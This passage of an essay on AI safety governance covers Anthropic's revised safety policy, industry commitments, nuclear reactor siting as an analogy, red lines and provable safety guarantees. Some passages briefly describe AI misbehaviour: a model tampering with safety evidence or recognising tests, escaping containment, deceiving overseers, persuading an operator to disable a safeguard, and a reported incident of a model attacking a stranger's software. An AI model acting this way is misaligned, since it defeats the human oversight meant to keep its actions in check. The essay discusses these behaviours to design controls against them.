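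The competition argument also leaves out the effect a pause could have had on others. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. A report concluding that the risk is unacceptable would be much less persuasive if the company released the model anyway.

### Whether it was ever binding

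In November 2026, the month Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation whose chair also signed, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* on 18 November.

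Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word is fairer to some of the earlier changes, which few people outside the field would have noticed. The more serious charge is that a promise doesn't mean much if its maker revises it when keeping it starts to look burdensome.

The text of the old policy partly supports this. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development. The second version was much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. So from October 2024, the promise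 to pause could lapse when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

Anthropic had described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models able to cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, many people took this promise as binding and the company did not correct them. Williams and Freund were worried about the change to the policy at first, partly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it more closely, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

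They compare three courses. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last, because honesty about constraints is better than a promise that nobody will keep. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could still have made on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability.

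Their preference makes sense if the company was never going to pause. But it means accepting that the fourth condition, the company's willingness to carry out an expensive response, had failed before anyone tested it. Changing a promise openly in advance is more honest than breaking it when it comes due, and it gives other people time to look for other protection, but anyone relying on the pause loses it either way.

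### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the current policy, version 3.4, contains what remains of the promise to delay. The appendix uses the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
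| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

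The table has no row for the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, a close race against a competitor that is careless or too secretive for anyone to judge. The situations it does cover may not come up often. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody was about to catch up. A single secretive competitor is enough to rule out the second row.

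Anthropic's reasoning is at least consistent, because these are the cases in which a delay would not let a less careful developer take the lead. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances, and the policy now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Williams and Freund describe the change from the old policy as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if others were lax. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

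### What followed the November crossing

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, basing this judgment on what it expected from future models. The policy sets out what the company plans to do once the threshold is met, alongside its more demanding advice for the industry.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
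|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Ambitious research into stronger security | A strong argument that theft won't make a catastrophe much more likely, even with top-tier states trying, which probably needs security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Insiders | Keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour | A strong argument that no employee, including the chief executive, could use their access to help cause a catastrophe |
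| Misaligned models | Test models systematically, and test the testing methods too | A strong argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence |
| Misuse by customers | Find more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do | A strong argument that no user will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |

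Most of Anthropic's plans describe work to do, whereas the recommendations describe results to achieve. The company could finish everything in the middle column and still have a system that fails the tests in the right-hand column. Nothing in the middle column requires it to slow down.

Non-binding goals can still get results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal about bug hunters on 6 October, almost three months early, though in February it had expressed only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It had compared its automated search with the results of bounty programmes it ran from April to September, which rewarded outsiders for getting past its biological weapons classifiers. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged its own success.

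The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold is outside review. If a risk report covers a highly capable model, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions, at least one independent reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic has to see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. This duty applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, but the November announcement concerned the company's overall rate of progress, so it's unclear from the policy whether the duty has begun. The next report isn't due until February 2027.

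Zinner found the announcement in an amended share prospectus. Anthropic posted no separate notice in its newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

Amodei announced some larger steps in his essay of 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of the weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that it was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had postponed the general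 release of some new models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and had restricted one model's use inside the company while it strengthened its monitoring.

These are real sacrifices. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will also try a much smaller step, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If the company trained such a model every three months, the wait would keep the newest one out of this research about 15% of the time, and researchers could still use the previous one.

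The delay counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, since critics of the February rewrite might not have expected one. It is weaker evidence that conditional commitments hold, because the company's plan for the threshold didn't require a delay. Amodei presented it as a precaution, not a response to any incident. He says Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That is a new conditional commitment of a sort, but its trigger is the company's own opinion. The same is true of his statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't tell in advance what would meet either condition, so they can't tell afterwards whether the company kept its word.

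### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made a joint version of the promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and publish the result before a summit in Paris the following February. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

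This commitment was broader than Anthropic's promise but vaguer, because each company chose its own triggers and responses. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such a framework by March 2026, including Anthropic. By that count, at least four signatories had none more than a year after the deadline.

Some companies published late or incomplete documents. Elon Musk's company xAI issued a draft in February 2025, gave itself three months to finish it and took six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. By contrast, OpenAI switched on its stronger biological safeguards for an agent in July 2025 as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

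These cases concern paperwork and affordable safeguards, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would give up a model it had already paid for. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. When several companies have clauses like this, one such release can allow all of them to relax their requirements.

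A newer agreement has a similar weakness. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

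### What could make a promise binding

Anthropic's board can change the policy on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for it, after consulting a trust that the company set up to protect its public mission. The company has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice. A rule that weaker terms take effect only after six months would be a small burden in ordinary times, and would stop a company from weakening a promise in the week it came due.

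The economist Oliver Hart, who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, shared a Nobel Prize for work on contracts that can't cover every eventuality. One lesson is that it matters a great deal who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. A conditional commitment about a technology with no reference design will leave most questions open, and so far the company that made the commitment has usually answered them.

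Outside verification takes away some of a developer's power to decide whether its own commitments have been triggered. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators like these could decide whether a trigger had occurred, which would address the problem that a developer penalises itself by declaring one. At present they can only report, and Anthropic can redact their evidence.

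A contract could add a penalty for breaking a promise. If keeping the promise would cost a company $5 billion in delayed sales, and evaluators would catch a breach half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion before the company could expect to lose money by breaking the promise. Investors would be a poor choice for the other party to the contract, because they may profit from the breach and agree to waive the penalty. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a better reason to enforce the penalty. With either party, a court would need terms more precise than "a strong argument".

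Mutual conditions might work without a penalty, depending on what the companies want. Suppose two companies each have a dangerous model and can either delay it or race ahead. Each values the result at 4 if both delay, 3 if it races while the other delays, 2 if both race, and 0 if it delays alone. If q is the chance that the other company delays, then delaying is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Delaying is the better choice if

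4q > q + 2, that is, if q > 2/3.

Both companies would like to delay, provided each is reasonably sure that the other will too. Inspectors with access to both could provide that assurance. But suppose racing while the other delays is worth 5, because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then worth 3q + 2, which is more than the 4q from delaying whatever the other company does, so inspection will not help. A penalty of 3 for racing would reverse this by reducing the value of racing to 3q − 1.

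Anthropic's appendix assumes that the first set of numbers is roughly right and that the problem is a lack of evidence. The critics suspect the second set is right. If so, someone has to be able to penalize every competitor, and in practice that means a government. Amodei has moved towards this view, since he now wants legislation that could delay training or release until the safeguards are ready.

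### Promises about the two imaginary systems

The company planning System A, the larger successor to today's models, can make a fairly specific promise. It knows which safeguards worked on smaller versions, and it can name the tests that would trigger stronger safeguards. The weights stay fixed after release, so the company can keep a promise to stop by withdrawing one file from use. The large amount of computation needed for training also limits the number of rivals. If five companies could build such a system, and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping a mutual promise, the chance that all five kept it would be about 77%.

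System B's new architecture needs far less computation. If 50 companies could build something like it, and each was as likely to keep the promise as before, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 8%. A pact among the largest developers might not include the company that builds such a system.

The developer of an AGI with a new architecture would find it hard to promise particular safeguards, because nobody would know which ones work on it. The developer could still promise to stop, but it would have to define what stopping includes. Ending sales would not be enough if the copies already working in hospitals and banks went on learning. The developer would have to specify who can freeze those copies, how quickly, and what the hospitals would use in the meantime. It would also need to build a way to freeze them, and write it into its contracts with customers, before releasing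 the first copy.

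## Safety requirements meant to hold for any design

A design-agnostic requirement is a condition that a system must meet however it is built, so people can write one without knowing which safeguards will work on a new architecture. A regulator could require distance between the system and anything it might harm, forbid certain behaviour, or demand a mathematical proof that the system will stay within set limits. Nuclear regulators started by requiring distance, when nearly every reactor was a new type.

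### How far to stay from a reactor

In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the government's reactors and later licensed private ones, set up a committee to advise it on their hazards. By 1948, as Mazuzan and Walker recount in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the committee had a rule of thumb for how much land the operator should control around a reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of this exclusion area in miles, and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. (People usually cite the rule from WASH-3, the committee's report of 1950.)

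| Thermal power | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kW | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| 100,000 kW | 3.2 miles | 31 square miles |
| 3,000,000 kW | 17 miles | 940 square miles |

The last row is a large modern power station, and its exclusion area would cover nearly as much land as Rhode Island.

The committee assumed an accident in which half of the reactor's fission products escaped in a cloud, with no building to contain them. It allowed for the weather and the time needed to evacuate. Someone at the edge of the area would still receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill and is roughly twelve times what US rules now allow there in two hours. The square root makes sense if the dose is proportional to the reactor's power, P, and falls with the square of the distance, R, because a fixed dose then requires a fixed P/R², in this case 10,000 kilowatts per square mile.

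The committee's formula for the inner zone needed only the reactor's heat output, because any fission reactor makes radioactive material roughly in proportion to its heat. An inspector could check the result with a map. The committee also wanted an outer zone with no large towns or important industry, but it could not find a formula for it because the hazard there depended on the type of reactor, the weather, the ground and the water.

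### Why containment displaced distance

Electricity companies wanted to build near their customers because long transmission lines are expensive, and clearing 940 square miles next to Chicago was unrealistic. General Electric's designers found an alternative while building a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. They put the reactor inside a large steel shell. Almost every American power reactor designed after that had a containment building.

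The distance formula assumed that the reactor had no containment building. If a building lets out only a hundredth as much radioactive material, the same dose occurs at a tenth of the distance, so 17 miles becomes 1.7. In 1959 the AEC's staff proposed an exclusion distance of a quarter of a mile for reactors below 100,000 kilowatts, where the old formula gave up to 3.2 miles. Under the formula, a cut that large is justified only if the building and other safety features hold back more than 99% of the release.

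A map doesn't show how much a reactor building leaks, though, so the reviewers had to go back to studying each design. In 1958 they considered a small reactor planned for Elk River, Minnesota. The company's accident analysis used the building's specified leak rate and gave a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem for anyone who stayed at the boundary for eight hours. The reviewers thought this was much too high to accept as a standard. They approved the site anyway, with conditions on the building and some extra land, and admitted they were relaxing their earlier practice.

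Companies also disliked fixed numbers in a rule. Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison asked whether his firm's Dresden plant counted as "large", since it was large in 1959 but would be small compared with the next generation. The AEC withdrew the 1959 proposal and adopted an interim rule in 1962. According to the text from the NRC, the AEC's successor, the interim rule's drafters expected experience with licensed plants to settle how far engineered safeguards could replace isolation.

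*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how, in 1966, reviewers of two large new reactors realised that a melted core might have enough energy to get through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment. Until then, according to Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, people had counted on the containment to hold in every case. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1965 draft design criteria had required the containment to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

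So the regulators had replaced a rule that covered reactors of any size with one that worked only up to a certain size, and they learned roughly where the limit was when companies applied to build bigger reactors. Going back to a rule based on distance would not have helped much. *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations* (Belles, Flanagan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1982 study which found that only very large exclusion zones would do much to reduce early deaths and injuries from a very large core melt. A zone of a mile or two would help in smaller accidents.

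Belles and colleagues describe a reactor's distance from towns as a surrogate for radiation dose. Regulators adopted it because they had little experience with reactors and little data on how reliable the safety systems were. Belles and colleagues think some newer reactors could be built closer to towns because they may release less radioactive material in an accident. AI regulators have the same two reasons to want a surrogate.

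### What corresponds to distance for AI

Distance offers no protection against an AI system, because a message can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. The nearest equivalent is to limit what passes between the system and the rest of the world. A company can train a model on computers with no outside connection. After training, it can restrict who uses the model, which tools and accounts the model can reach, and how many copies run at once. These limits can work very well. When researchers replayed the UK AI Security Institute's hacking incident in a simulator with no internet connection, Mythos 5 attacked in run after run but harmed nobody.

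The strictest version limits the system's output. Suppose a system can only reply by choosing one of four answers that its owners wrote in advance. The owners can think through what would happen after each answer, and their conclusions hold for any architecture. If the system can give 20 yes-or-no answers a day, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, which is too many to consider one at a time. A system that writes ordinary text has far too many possible outputs for this kind of analysis.

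AI developers have no equivalent of P, the reactor's power, in the reactor formula. A reactor's power limits how much radioactive material it can contain, but the computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how much harm the model could do. The harm also doesn't weaken with distance, because a stolen copy of a model's weights works just as well in another country.

Unlike a reactor, an AI system may also look for ways to escape containment. A network restriction that held every earlier model may fail against one that is better at finding software flaws, much as containment buildings that suited small reactors proved doubtful for large ones. The commercial pressure to relax containment is at least as strong as it was on the electricity companies, since an AGI with no email or bank account can't found a company for its owner.

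Isolating a system from outside networks during training still looks worthwhile. Inspectors can check the isolation by examining the cables, and the developer gives up less than it would by isolating a finished product. However, a model meant to use the web needs practice using it, and a copy of the web is an imperfect substitute. Isolation during training also gives no protection once the developer connects the system to its customers.

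### Red lines

A red line is a prohibition that applies to every system and every developer. In September 2025, campaigners presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. The call urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had encouraged countries to enforce such limits through their own laws and international cooperation.

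Governments have been slow to agree on common safety requirements for AI. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, as Xinhua reports in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He proposed a timetable of one year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

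The Global Call doesn't name any specific prohibitions. That probably made it easier to sign, but it leaves governments with most of the work of defining the red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) recommends that a red line be clear, meaning well defined and measurable, and that crossing it be obviously unacceptable. Many possible red lines meet only one of these criteria. A ban on training a model with more than a certain amount of computation is clear, but many people wouldn't find a violation obviously unacceptable. A ban on AI systems that deceive the public has the opposite problem, because such deception is obviously unacceptable but hard to define and measure.

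Some proposed red lines restrict what people do with AI, such as using it to score citizens' behaviour. Participants at a meeting in Geneva wanted to derive red lines from human rights law and to include uses of AI that are incompatible with human dignity, according to a report by the Global Network Initiative. Red lines on the system's own behaviour, which apply whatever its user asks for, are more relevant to AGI.

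| Forbidden behaviour | How precise it is | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into someone else's computer | Fairly precise, since criminal law already covers it | Victims' reports and network records |
| Copying itself to a new computer without permission | Fairly precise, once someone defines "permission" and decides whether a retrained copy counts | Network traffic, if the developer hands over its records |
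| Pretending to be a real person | Precise, apart from parody and consent | Samples of what the system produces |
| Running a power grid without human oversight | Vague, because a person who approves everything might count as oversight | Whether someone has the means to overrule the system |
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Vague at the edges, because textbooks help too | Test results, although the tests have to stay partly secret |
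| Deceiving its overseers | Vague | Very little |

The first row is the most promising. The stranger whose software project Mythos 5 attacked could have reported the attack without knowing anything about the model's weights. The last row is the hardest, because a false statement is a deception only if the system had reason to know better. Showing that takes some insight into how the system works, so this red line is design-agnostic only in its wording.

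Outsiders also cannot prove compliance with any of the six rows by observation, although a single incident can prove a violation. Nuclear regulators had similar trouble with their targets. Wellock describes an informal goal of 1 in 10 million a year for any one kind of major accident, such as a failure to shut the reactor down when something else goes wrong. By the 3/n rule for clean test runs, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 30,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A complete prohibition is stricter still, so an AI regulator would have to accept some stated failure rate. It would also have to worry that the system recognises the tests.

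Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes borrowing from cybersecurity, where companies define a limit, test it and then show that they comply. This seems realistic for limits on break-ins and impersonation. A developer could keep records that it can't alter, let outside testers try to provoke violations, and pay a reward to anyone who succeeds. That would show that the company had searched hard for violations and had adequate records to search. It would be weak evidence about behaviour that the system might show only in rare circumstances, which is why some researchers want a proof.

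### Proving that a tank won't overflow

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can't provide the assurance people demand of aircraft and reactors. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, and users got around its protections within a day of its release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that developers of AI systems above some level of risk or ability should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would have three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

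A simple example shows what such a proof contains. Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a town's water tank, which is 100 centimetres deep, and decides once a minute whether the valve should be open.

- **World model:** with the valve open, the water rises by at most 5 centimetres in a minute. With the valve closed, it doesn't rise. The gauge is never wrong by more than 2 centimetres.
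- **Specification:** the water never rises above 100 centimetres.

Engineers put a short program between the AI and the valve. The program keeps the valve closed whenever the gauge reads more than 93 centimetres. If the program lets the valve open, the gauge reads 93 or less, so the true level is at most 95, and a minute later it is at most 100. If the program keeps the valve closed, the water doesn't rise. So if the water is at or below 100 centimetres now, it will be at or below 100 a minute from now, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute.

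This proof does not depend on how the AI works. The AI could be a language model, an architecture that nobody has invented yet, or a program that chooses at random, and the tank would still not overflow, provided that the AI can affect only the valve. This makes the approach attractive for a technology with no reference design. It also avoids the far harder task of proving something about what a large neural network will decide.

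The guarantee can also be probabilistic. Suppose the valve has at most a 1 in a billion chance of sticking open in any minute. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance that it sticks during the year is at most 525,600 in a billion, or about 0.05%. The chance of an overflow can't be higher than that.

Suppose the tank has no lid and a storm fills it, or the water company raises the pressure in the pipe and the level starts rising by 7 centimetres a minute, or the AI persuades the operator to switch off the program. In each case the proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer match the real system. The specification is also incomplete, because an AI that never opens the valve satisfies it while the town runs out of water.

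### The hard parts

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the danger when in doubt. A model of the tank needs a few numbers. If an AGI runs a business, the model has to describe customers, rivals, employees and courts mathematically, including how they would respond to something they have never seen before.

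Writing the specification is no easier. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of forbidding any action that might plausibly cause harm to a person, and acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally, though theorists have proposed definitions. Steven Byrnes doubted that anyone could write a workable list, even in English, of what an AGI must not do.

A world model can also be accurate on average but wrong in the cases that matter for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to rely on, because errors in what the system observes, remembers or evaluates can still lead to unsafe decisions. A capable AI makes this worse by searching through many plans. If the model wrongly approves 1 in 10,000 unsafe plans, an AI that considers a million unsafe plans while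 looking for an especially profitable one will find about 100 that the model approves.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, using several world models and several specifications so that the guarantee doesn't depend on any single one. This should catch many mistakes if the models go wrong in different places, but it will catch fewer if their builders all learned about the world from the same data.

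They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is an encouraging example of what theory can do, but bridge builders at least knew what a bridge was for and roughly what would cross it. Designing an AGI's world model also requires a theory of people, rather than the theory of iron and steel that bridge builders needed.

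Research since 2024 has advanced unevenly. The verifier once looked like a serious bottleneck because formal proofs took experts a very long time to write. In July 2025, AI systems from Harmonic and ByteDance proved most of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI systems have since moved on to research mathematics. A small, well-tested program can check such proofs, which is unusually convenient for safety work because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them, even if it has bad intentions.

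Research on world models has progressed more slowly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent learn a predictive model of its surroundings and a simplified version that a program can analyse formally. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure how far the simplified version departed from the learned model. The paper is mainly a research agenda, and an error measured in one environment may differ in another.

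AI can also help write world models and specifications, but people can't check these the way they check a proof. Lean will reject a false step in a proof, but it can't detect that a specification leaves out the town's drinking water. For the next few years, the approach looks most useful for jobs in which only a few kinds of things can go wrong, such as the work of the calendar agent whose possible actions Doshi and colleagues searched exhaustively. That is a long way from AGI, although an AGI could do some of those jobs behind the same sort of barrier.

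### Whether a checkable rule can be a meaningful one

The reactor formula was easy to check and addressed the real danger. AI rules seldom do both. A ban on internet access during training is easy to check, but a system could comply and then do all its damage after release. A ban on deceiving overseers is much closer to what people fear, but successful deception looks just like honesty from outside, so checking compliance requires knowledge of the system's workings that even its developers mostly lack.

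There is still a good case for preferring the checkable rule. A regulator with few staff can apply it, and a foreign government can verify it without seeing a company's secrets, which matters a great deal for the kind of treaty the Global Call proposes. It also leaves less room for optimistic estimates, because something like a reactor's distance from Chicago can be measured. Wellock reports that in a dispute about whether a reactor might fail to shut down, General Electric put the chance at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, more than ten billion times higher.

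A drawback of simple rules is that people start to treat them as the goal. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's safety committee, explained that its members had been reluctant to write down siting criteria because these might "acquire a sanctity beyond their value." A company that has unplugged its training computers may feel it has dealt with safety. A crude rule also has to be very strict to be safe, so it stops many harmless projects along with the dangerous ones. People whose projects are blocked will press for exceptions, some of which will be justified.

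A proof seems to offer a solution, since anyone can run the checker and the theorem can be about the actual danger. Outsiders still have to judge whether the world model is accurate, but that takes knowledge of tanks, hospitals or markets, and very little knowledge of AI. This is a real improvement when a machine that nobody understands acts on something that engineers understand well. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had the same advantage, but it disappears when the AI acts mainly on people.

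Where no proof is available, it is probably best to start with a crude, strict rule and grant exceptions to developers who show how their own system works. This puts the burden of proof on whoever knows most about the design, and a developer that knows very little about its system stays under the strict rule. American reactor siting developed roughly this way, though no one quite planned it.

That history also shows how an exception can become routine. The reviewers at Elk River granted one reluctantly. Builders of later reactors relied on containment as a matter of course, and it then became doubtful whether the buildings could contain an accident in a larger core. An exception for an AI system should therefore state the size and abilities of the system it covers, and it should lapse when the developer builds a more capable one. Developers will dislike this because they want to sell their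 newest system.

### Strict rules for Systems A and B

The developers of System A, the larger successor to today's models, could reasonably apply for exceptions. They have years of records from smaller models, showing which restrictions held and which ones users got around. They could use these records to argue, for example, that System A should have web access during its first month while an outside team watches. The reviewers would have to remember 1966 and ask whether any of the restrictions worked only because the earlier models were too weak to break them.

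System B is more like a reactor in 1948, with a new design and almost no operating record, so the strict rule suits it. The rule would be harder to enforce, however, because a reactor is difficult to hide, while System B needs so little computation that a small firm might train it in an ordinary office. Inspectors can't examine cables in a building they don't know about. Isolation would also be a bigger drawback for System B's developers, because the system is valuable largely for what it learns at work. It could still learn from material that staff bring in by hand, but this would be slow.

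The proof for a barrier like the program on the water tank doesn't refer to System B's weights, so unlike a test result, it holds just as well after a month of learning as on the first day. A hospital could let a copy of System B adjust a drug pump if a separate program limited the dose and doctors had a well-tested model of how patients respond to the drug. It couldn't get a similar proof for letting the same copy advise the doctors, because nobody has a model of what doctors will do with the advice.

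## How law can regulate a technology before its design is known

Legislatures can make a rule on isolating AI systems binding, but someone first has to write it in terms that an inspector or a court can apply to a machine nobody has built yet. Lawmakers can name the parts a machine must have, set an outcome it must achieve, or require its maker to follow a process. Each approach requires the regulator to know different things.

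### Parts, outcomes and processes

A regulator could order a reactor's owner to install two cooling pumps of an approved type, each with its own power supply. An inspector can check this quickly, and the owner knows exactly what to buy. But the regulator has to know what a good design looks like, and the rule is useless for a reactor that cools itself without pumps.

The regulator could instead require that cooling fail less than once in 50,000 demands, and let the owner decide how to achieve that. An outcome rule like this covers many more designs, but someone has to be able to measure or calculate the outcome. Companies can also cheat. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model may learn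 to recognise tests even if nobody intends it to.

A regulator needs less knowledge to write a process rule, which requires the owner to look for hazards, write down how it will control them, follow its own plan and report accidents. The regulator can impose such a rule on a company whose product nobody understands. But a company can complete every step and still leave a plant or aircraft dangerous, as the people who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did.

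Outcome rules often assume a design without mentioning one. For example, an older US reactor rule limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident. That limit only makes sense for reactors with such tubes, and some newer designs dissolve the fuel in molten salt and have none.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a problem that affects all three kinds of rule. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Cars are the usual example. In 1900 a government could have shaped the industry in almost any way, but few people foresaw smog or suburbs.

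Collingridge recommended choices that people can reverse, so that mistakes are quick to find and practical to fix. He didn't think better forecasting would be a solution. The spare fuel channels at Hanford were an example of a reversible choice. The legal equivalents are licences that expire, duties to report problems early, and a requirement that the machine have a working off switch.

The dilemma describes a tendency, and late control sometimes works. For example, governments removed lead from petrol, although it took them decades. But late control helps little if the harm is irreversible, as Steven Byrnes worries it could be with AGI.

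*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Lawmakers who act too soon may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious risks. The paper proposes passing laws that produce evidence, then using that evidence in later laws. This is sensible as long as lawmakers can still influence the technology when the evidence arrives.

In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declared that it had authority over commercial fusion machines, but told its staff not to spend much on rules until commercial use became more predictable. It has since proposed a fusion rule and finished a separate rule for new kinds of fission reactor.

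### Part 53 and the design that each applicant brings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its older rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water. In 2019 Congress told the agency to write a technology-inclusive rule, one that sets safety outcomes for a class of machines without prescribing one type. The resulting rule, Part 53 of the federal nuclear regulations, has been in force since 29 April 2026. Companies can use either it or the older rules.

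Suppose a company wants a licence for a reactor cooled by molten salt. In outline, it has to do the following:

1. Accept the main safety function that the rule sets for every reactor, which is to limit the release of radioactive material, and the dose limits that go with it.
2. Name the other functions that its own machine needs, such as controlling the chain reaction, removing heat, and preventing dangerous chemical reactions.
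3. Choose design features to perform each function, and state how well each feature must work.
4. Search for sequences of events that could defeat those features, from common faults to very rare ones, and estimate the likelihood and consequences of each.
5. Show by analysis, tests or experience that each feature works, allowing for the way parts affect one another across the whole plant.
6. Show that safety does not depend entirely on any single feature or human action.

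These steps don't specify a coolant, a fuel or a pump. But the company needs a concept to complete the second step, and for the fifth it needs a detailed design and computer codes that it has qualified for accident conditions. Part 53 therefore lets the applicant choose the design but still requires one.

### The fusion proposal

Fusion was a better test of whether law can come before design, because the industry still hasn't settled on a design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (26 February 2026) counts 29 fusion companies based in the United States. They are developing tokamaks, stellarators and several other designs, using at least three fuel combinations.

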